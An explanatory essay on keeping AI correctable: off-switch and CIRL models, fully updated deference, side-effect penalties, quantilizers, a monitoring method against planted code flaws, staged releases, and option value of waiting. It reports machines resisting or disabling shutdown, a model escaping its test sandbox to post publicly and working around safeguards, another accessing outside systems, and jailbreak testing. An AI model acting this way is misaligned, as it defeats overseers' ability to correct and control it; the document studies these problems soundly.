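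Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because the goal is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. This is a problem for using the same approach on very capable systems, which will have many more options than a robot in a game.

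### When the human's answer doesn't settle the matter

Even a small chance of error can give an assistant reason to stop deferring to its user. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that might book a hotel for its user. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. But her answer could be misleading because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because the assistant mishears her. If the chance of this is more than about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking.

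That threshold is low because the bad bookings are only slightly bad. They are worth −5 on average, while the good ones are worth 45, so cancelling a good booking does far more harm than making a bad one. An assistant that doesn't ask here is arguably behaving sensibly. People also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as in the model of human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use. It is more worrying if the assistant misjudges the stakes.

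Neth also distinguishes a machine that defers, and so does what the human decides, from one that only learns from her answer and can still act against it. Suppose the human in the earlier example errs 45% of the time. If she says no, the probability that the action is good falls only from 60% to 55%, so a robot free to choose would go ahead anyway.

Even the value of learning depends on assumptions about the agent. The standard theorem that free information never hurts applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability, but following those rules exactly is computationally intractable in general. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can also have good reason to avoid information, because the information might mislead it. People may well want machines to be cautious in that way, but this would weaken the theorem's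 guarantee.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether this kind of disobedience is desirable or a flaw. The answer seems to depend on whether the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose a human who errs 5% of the time tells a robot not to take an action. If the robot initially gave the action a 60% chance of being good, valid reasoning lowers that to 7%, and it stops. If its designers mistakenly set the initial estimate at 99%, the same reasoning lowers it only to 84%, and the robot goes ahead.

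*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this the central objection. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the version of Russell's method in which the person helps the machine learn. In the paper's main example, a programming mistake reverses a sign in the machine's reward function in one game out of ten. In half of those games, the machine assigns a value of 54 to an action that would reduce the human's reward by 50, and it takes that action even when she tells it to shut down. This happens in 5% of games and lowers her average reward by 2.5 per game. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so she expects to lose overall whatever instructions she gives.

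Carey then adds a hard-coded command that always shuts the machine down. The human can now expect to gain 0.9 per game. But the faulty machine will take a route that avoids the state in which the command works, if there is one. A large reward for shutting down makes a correctly programmed machine shut down too, so it does no useful work. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would otherwise have received fails if the detour brings even a trivial benefit.

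Carey says a less crude mistake than a sign error, such as a wrong prior (the machine's starting beliefs about what people want), would cause the same trouble. In the off-switch game, whether the robot allows shutdown depends on many other things working correctly, but people need an off switch most when something else has failed. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, verified part of the system is correct.

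### A machine that has finished learning

Even a machine that starts out suitably uncertain about its goal may not stay that way. *Problem of fully updated deference*, from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment, describes a machine that gives each of three goals a one-third probability of being the true one. It begins to pursue the first. When its programmers walk towards the shutdown button, it infers that the first goal is wrong, leaving two.

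Suppose the machine could score 100 on either remaining goal if it knew which was right, but only 50 by compromising between them. Suppose also that its programmers know the true goal and could score 60 on their own. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the machine could do better still by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows the true goal, and then scoring 100. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

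Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged the gap. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They noted that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

This matters only if the machine ends up with the wrong goal, and the objection is that it may, because its designers gave it a faulty rule for learning. Astral Codex Ten's example is a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It has a reason to listen to people only until it learns which colour that is.

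Russell answered the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that a machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given zero probability to every better one. If they had ruled out the exact right goal but allowed one that would give people 99.9% of the benefit, he said, people would probably still be far better off than on their own. He also rejected the complaint that learning preferences merely moves the problem up a level, arguing that it is real progress to write a correct algorithm for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, even if you can't work out the answer in your head.

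Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he thought that any rule people currently know how to state would lead a machine to a goal far from human values. The machine can stop deferring before it is certain, once it estimates that further evidence won't be worth collecting. He argued that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that does the right thing without being correctable, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent.

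Yudkowsky seems to have the better argument on the narrow question of whether uncertainty provides a backup. Russell's design seems to preserve the power to intervene that Wiener described, even if the machine lacks a correct purpose, but in the long run it does so only if the learning rule is good. A good enough rule would eventually provide the correct purpose anyway. The design is still useful in the meantime, because a machine with a lot left to learn may defer for a long time, and its developers can use that time to find mistakes.

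It is also unclear how to build such a machine. Astral Codex Ten argues that today's training methods, which gradually adjust a network towards higher scores, have no natural place to insert uncertainty about the goal. Russell replied that this applies only to systems built on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep-learning researcher, told Wolchover that deep learning could achieve what Russell wants with more research. Russell sees two major difficulties. People's behaviour is so far from rational that it may be a poor guide to their preferences, and their preferences change. A machine might change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

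### Penalising the loss of options

Another way to keep a goal correctable is to discourage the machine from doing things that a later correction couldn't repair, such as breaking expensive equipment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which designers update a proxy at intervals, doesn't include such damage.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for the task:

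total reward = task reward − β × penalty

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here c is the current state of the world, and b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The sum runs over all N possible states s. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, from 0 (it can't) to 1 (it certainly can). The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to possible states. β sets how much that loss matters compared with the task. With a suitable β, the agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

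Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses a point with each step. If it takes the shortest path, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box is permanently stuck. If it takes a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the side.

A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, does not help. Even after the sideways push, the agent can't restore the original arrangement exactly, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the short path. Relative reachability also accounts for the size of the loss. For example, if the corner push ruled out 60 of 100 states and the sideways push only 2, the penalties with β = 10 would be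 6 and 0.2, a large enough difference to justify a detour of a few steps. In the experiment, the agents with this penalty took the safe path, and the agents with the simpler penalty or none pushed the box into the corner.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer's eating it would be irreversible. In a third gridworld, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns points for rescuing it. If the agent compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may rescue the vase, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt to break. The agent avoids both problems if it compares each action with doing nothing at that step and looks ahead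 to delayed effects.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options differently. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing, and λ plays the same role as β. The idea is that breaking a vase makes it harder to pursue every goal that involves vases. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has listed it. In the gridworld experiments, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent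 side effects.

Their most interesting result comes from a simulation that shuts the agent down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. With the new penalty, it left the switch alone and gave up the goal. The formula penalises increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, and avoiding shutdown greatly increases its ability to pursue nearly all of them, because an agent that is off can't pursue any. An agent with an earlier form of relative reachability, which penalised only decreases, disabled the switch.

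Attainable utility preservation passed all five of their tests, and that earlier form of relative reachability passed three. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline and the decision to penalise increases, and expect relative reachability to pass too with those changes. A version of their method that couldn't simulate future steps failed the off-switch test, because disabling the switch seems like a small change to an agent that looks only one step ahead.

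These penalties avoid part of Carey's objection because they don't require a correct model of what people want, but they do require a sensible definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The agent then isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The penalties can also prevent useful work. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent's ability to do anything else, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task.

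Scale is probably the biggest obstacle. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues say this is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. Turner and colleagues' method needs only a set of auxiliary goals, but the agent must still learn how well it could achieve each one. A cruder approach is to rate an agent's actions in advance by how easily someone could reverse them, which avoids these calculations.

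### Choosing at random from the good options

Agents with these penalties still search for the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that doesn't. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts with a distribution of actions that people have some reason to trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by the stated goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it approaches an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action the person might take.

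Taylor proved that the expected harm from using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from following the original distribution. This is because the quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the probability and scales it up to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The bound therefore applies to any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to put in the goal.

Suppose a person would take some disastrous action once in a million choices, and a flawed goal ranks that action highest. An agent that maximises the goal will take it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will take it at most once in 10,000 choices, but it also gives up whatever the very best actions would have achieved.

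A one-in-10,000 risk of disaster per choice is still serious for a system that makes many choices. Over 10,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, compared with about 1% for the person. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Obtaining a trusted distribution is a further difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked any particular apple. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. For tasks that no person has ever done, there may be no such distribution.

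Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the performance guarantee also requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Without this limit, human demonstrations might be acceptable on average only because a few excellent actions make up for some terrible ones, and the quantilizer might keep the terrible ones and discard the excellent ones.

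Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned forwards. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximising agents on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of human players on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

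### Use in language models

Language models suit quantilization in one respect, because their initial training on human text gives them a ready-made starting distribution. Developers sometimes have a model write several answers and keep the one that scores highest. Choosing among n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as before, so a bound like Taylor's applies. But the bound is only as reassuring as the original distribution, which is learned from human text that contains many bad ideas.

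*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that weakening optimisation as a safeguard would significantly reduce performance, because the restriction applies to all of an agent's planning, good and bad. It concludes that the method won't be worth that loss. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which language-model agents trained this way, with feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step, avoided multi-step reward hacks.

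Attainable utility preservation has influenced at least one method for language-model agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three fixes for each of 300 real software problems, with different amounts of effort. For about half the problems, they secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored every fix without knowing what flaws to look for.

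The penalty for a fix was the total difference between its scores and those of the minimal fix, which the researchers knew to be free of planted flaws. The method chose the fix with the best balance between effort and penalty. Each time it chose a fix with a planted flaw, it increased the penalty's weight, and each time it chose a safe fix, it reduced the weight slightly. This kept the rate of flaws close to a target set by the researchers.

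| Method | Chosen fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, with a target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, with a target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method also kept ethical violations fairly close to the target in text-based games. These results show that weaker models can restrain a stronger one, but at the 5% target the agent solved only about half as many problems as it did when unrestrained.

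It also has little to do with reversibility. Overman and Bayati replaced Turner and colleagues' auxiliary goals with the weaker models' opinions, so the penalty measures how different a fix looks from the minimal one, not whether anyone could undo its effects. The method's level of caution is also set by counting failures after they happen, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable for flaws that someone can later find and patch, but a single irreversible failure would be counted too late for any adjustment to help.

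## The view that AI should be released in steps and corrected from use

Overman and Bayati's method adjusted its caution by counting failures. Many AI developers release systems in a similar way. They give a new system to a few people, watch what goes wrong, fix it, and then give more people access. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this iterative deployment. Supporters of the approach argue that some faults will appear only in use, because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose system. They think it is better to find those faults while the system is still fairly weak and few people depend on it.

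### Why testing is not enough

Suppose a fault appears in one session out of 10,000. A developer who runs 1,000 test sessions has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the public runs 100 million sessions, the fault will appear about 10,000 times. In a limited trial of 100,000 sessions, it would appear about ten times, which is probably enough for the developer to notice it and would do a thousandth of the damage.

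Tests can also miss some of the ways people use a system after release. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that the chatbot's developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. If so, more tests with short conversations would not have revealed the problem.

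OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more recent example, a model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case it was told to post a result only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it got out of its closed test environment and also posted the result on a public site. OpenAI's tests had not captured this kind of behaviour.

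OpenAI suspended its staff's access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The replay was small and OpenAI evaluated the results itself, but supporters of gradual release hope for this sequence of events.

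### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. It first published only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's parameters, because it was concerned that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although readers found the text convincing and it was hard to detect.

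OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps, because each one made model weights public. The delay gave it nine months to look for misuse of weaker versions before anyone outside the company had unrestricted use of the strongest.

OpenAI later concluded that its caution with GPT-2 had rested on a mistaken assumption about how AI would develop. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that assumption, developers can only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so developers can learn how to make each one safe by using the one before. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and it also gives society time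 to adapt.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account of GPT-2. The Decoder reports that he argued the gradual release already followed iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution given what they knew then. He seems to be right, since OpenAI released the model in stages and looked for misuse between them. OpenAI's page now says that it "initially" didn't release GPT-2. thezvi quotes the passage without that word in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, so OpenAI may have revised the page.

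In July 2026, OpenAI put more weight on control. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," it wrote, so developers must also monitor models closely in use, have safeguards that can interrupt them, and be able to suspend them or return to an earlier version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so the stepwise approach now includes use by the company's own staff.

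### Restricted releases in 2026

In 2026 several developers gave their strongest models first to people who defend computer systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in early April by offering Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities".

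The partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and required them to meet its security standards. It wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release, and knew of no other developer that did.

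A week later Anthropic announced that its safeguards were now robust enough. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but in Fable 5 separate AI systems look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would broadly defeat the safeguards, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

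On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic complied by withdrawing both models from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government seemed to be worried about one narrow jailbreak, and the demonstration the company had seen uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and that Anthropic restored public access to Fable at the end of June. Anthropic kept the two tiers, and by September Fable 5.1 was open to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures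 and safeguards* (2026).

Google also staged access to its models. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reports that in July Google reserved a specialised security model for governments and trusted partners, without publishing how it chose them. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's strongest model and called its cybersecurity abilities state-of-the-art, which is presumably why selected cybersecurity defenders got it first. Google opened it on 10 November to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to a plan that costs at least $100 a month, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

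| Model | First outside access | Wider access | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Anyone, but only the smallest version | Anyone, full version | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners | The public, through Fable 5 with added safeguards | About 2 months |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cybersecurity defenders | Paying subscribers, developers and businesses | 13 days |

The length of the delay doesn't show how much a developer learned. A developer also learns little about misuse from a release restricted to vetted defenders, because they have no wish to attack anyone. The main benefit of such a release is that defenders can start fixing flaws before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic had to rely on testers to imitate attackers, and the government objected only three days after the public got access.

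### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor think society already adopts AI in steps, whatever developers do. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it could still transform the economy. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow spread of those products through institutions. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around it. Similarly, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

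Safety concerns further slow the process of improving AI through use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely expand each round of driving much beyond the last. Regulators also impose limits, such as the US rules on medical devices.

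Their example of why caution is sensible is a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which almost gives away the answer in old records. But a warning is useful to a doctor only before they have acted, when there is no prescription for the tool to use.

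The example strongly supports the claim that use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that caution keeps faulty systems out of important work, since hospitals were already using this one.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip argument in the same way. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important. But Bostrom's example of an AI that must make its sponsor happy was meant to cover this case, because the AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to do something else. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, that developers already test for it, and that better AI also makes it easier to detect.

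### Resilience rather than prevention

A society can prepare to absorb harms it cannot predict. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience and prefer it to nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who has access to powerful AI. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce because many people already know how to build AI, and dangerous to rely on because one leak could defeat it. Resilience includes early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and better defences at the places attackers target. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

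More cautiously, they also recommend encouraging competition through open-weight models. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong about the future of AI.

They have since clarified their position. In a September 2025 guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, and that some readers had misunderstood the word "normal". In 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but wanted stronger government action on safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they stress that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker doesn't need to wait for institutions to adapt.

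Protection from misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. The original essay said that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. The 2026 reply warns that AI might temporarily upset that balance, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they expect it to help for only a few months because open-weight models are close behind. They still want governments to use those months to build resilience, though they admit that the US government has so far done little.

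### What the view needs to be true

Gradual release works if harm appears early and stays small, developers can reverse a release, and they wait to learn from it before making the next one. Its supporters argue that some of these conditions hold and assume others.

Supporters of gradual release back the claim that harm shows early mainly with examples, which are necessarily faults that somebody noticed. In one incident, OpenAI's long-running model wrote openly that it was working around a safeguard. A model that hid its intentions would have been harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a counterexample. Critics have blamed social media's recommendation algorithms for many harms, but tracing a harm to an algorithm is so hard that the research is still contested and regulators have acted slowly.

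OpenAI mostly assumes that harm will stay small. It points out that models have become steadily more useful, but steady improvement can still cross a dangerous threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity ability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Narayanan and Kapoor do argue that harm will stay small, but their argument from slow adoption covers accidents much better than attacks. They also describe their forecast as the median outcome, so worse outcomes remain possible.

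Small trials are also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10 million sessions, a trial of 100,000 sessions has a 99% chance of missing it. Among 100 million public sessions, it will appear about ten times. That matters little if the fault is a rude reply, but a great deal if a single occurrence would be catastrophic.

OpenAI treats the ability to reverse a step as a requirement. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a developer can quickly end access to a hosted model, though it can't undo everything the model has done. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, accept some releases that nobody can recall and trust society to cope with the results, so their version of the view requires society to be resilient before harm occurs.

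Developers largely decide for themselves whether to wait before the next step, and they sometimes do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning to strengthen safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. Anthropic had also worked on Fable 5's safeguards for months. But it expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and that expectation gives a developer a reason to take the next step before it has finished learning from the current one.

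## The view that waiting is worth something when a step cannot be undone

Releasing AI in steps works best when the developer can undo each step. If it can't, waiting may be better, even when the evidence so far favours going ahead. Economists worked out why in the 1970s while thinking about forests and roads.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. Deciding whether to develop a wilderness by comparing the value of the development with the wilderness's expected value if left alone is biased towards development. People may later find out what the wilderness is worth, and they can use that knowledge only if they have preserved it.

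Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made the same point about a ring road that would run through public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible decisions too often. This holds even if the planners are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff, so the argument for waiting doesn't depend on risk aversion.

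### A two-period example

Suppose a developer could deploy an AI system for two periods. In each period, the system produces benefits worth 10 if it is safe and damage worth 30 if it is harmful. The developer thinks it is safe with probability 0.8, so each period of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and deploying it permanently is worth 4.

That number is positive, so the usual rule would be to go ahead. But suppose the developer could wait one period, learn whether the system is safe, and deploy it only if it is. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The developer loses the first period's average benefit of 2 but avoids an expected loss of 6 in the second.

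Deploying now is the best option if, after one period, the developer knows the truth and can end the deployment without loss. It is worth 2 in the first period and 8 in the second.

| Choice | The developer learns the truth after one period | The developer learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, permanently | 4 | 4 |
| Deploy now, with the power to end it free | 10 | 4 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 8 | 2 |

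Waiting is the better choice only if the deployment is permanent and the developer learns something by waiting. If the developer learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a period later and has lost 2. Supporters of gradual release often have a different case in mind, in which the developer can learn only from the system's use. In that case, waiting is worth 2 and deploying with the ability to stop is worth 10.

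Real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a period of testing would expose a harmful system with probability d and would never flag a safe one as harmful. Waiting is then worth 2 + 6d, which is better than permanent deployment if d is more than one third. Or suppose the developer will learn whether the system is harmful even if it doesn't wait, but with probability η it won't be able to end the deployment. Deploying now is then worth 10 − 6η, which is better than waiting if η is less than one third. The tests and the off switch don't have to be perfect, but a developer needs some idea of how reliable they are.

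The power to stop is also less useful if most of the damage comes early. If a harmful system did damage worth more than 40 in its first period, waiting would be better even if the developer could then end the deployment without further loss.

### What the option is worth

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of preservation "quasi-option value". Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of postponing a project if you will learn something in the meantime, minus the value of postponing it if you won't. In the example it is 8 − 2 = 6.

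Whether to wait depends on both the quasi-option value and what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to deploy in the second period even after learning nothing. In this example, the simple option value is 2. The developer should deploy now only if doing so is worth more than the sum of the two values. Deploying now is worth 4 and the sum is 8, so the developer should wait.

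Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to companies. They define option value as the gain from being able to wait rather than having to choose now or never. In the example, this gain is 8 − 4 = 4. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the older name for this quantity, so readers comparing published figures should check which quantity each figure measures.

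Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal odds, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building it now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises raises the expected profit to $386. Pindyck writes that a firm "kills" its option to wait when it invests now, and that it should count that loss as part of the cost of investing.

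But waiting isn't always right for this firm. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build it at once, because the income it would lose by waiting a year would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. Pindyck also notes that a company may have to invest quickly if a competitor is about to enter a market that has room for only one firm. AI developers often say they are in that position.

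It is hard to say how large these values are in practice. The OECD cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, which found that option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the chance to learn more for a year accounted for over three quarters of what people would pay. We can learn little about AI from either result, but the Costa Rican one suggests that a careful calculation of option value won't make a decision sound if the basic estimates of benefit and harm are badly wrong.

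The theory's results are also less simple when the choice is *how much* to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty and irreversibility favour caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

### Committing a little to learn a lot

A developer can usually choose how widely to deploy a system. Suppose the developer in the example can learn whether the system is safe only through use, and can't withdraw it from anywhere it has been used. If it deploys the system to a tenth of its customers at the start, the first period is worth 0.2. In the second period, it deploys the system everywhere if it is safe, which adds 8, and a tenth of the harm continues if it isn't, which subtracts 0.6. The total is 7.6, compared with 4 for deploying everywhere at the start and 2 for waiting.

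This is close to what supporters of gradual release recommend. It works only if a tenth of the customers are enough to reveal the problem and a tenth of the deployment does only a tenth of the damage. The second assumption is reasonable for bad medical advice but fails for a model whose weights leak, since one leaked copy is enough to cause the full damage.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses a similar choice for companies that buy AI. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, is concerned with systems becoming obsolete and doesn't model the harm they might do. A company that installs AI throughout its business can't recover the cost, and the installed system benefits only partly from later progress in AI, so faster progress can be a reason to delay. A pilot is better than waiting if what the company learns from it is worth more than it costs. Greater uncertainty about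 future AI makes both piloting and waiting more attractive relative to committing now.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) extends the argument from one project to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case a disaster strikes at some unknown time and every sector using the technology suffers continuing damage. Some sectors can then switch back, but others cannot. The paper's example of the second kind is secondary education, where it may be impossible to withdraw language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

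Society learns by watching. The longer the disaster fails to happen, the less likely it is that one is coming. If we simplify by assuming that a sector produces equally well with either technology at the start, it should adopt the new one when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

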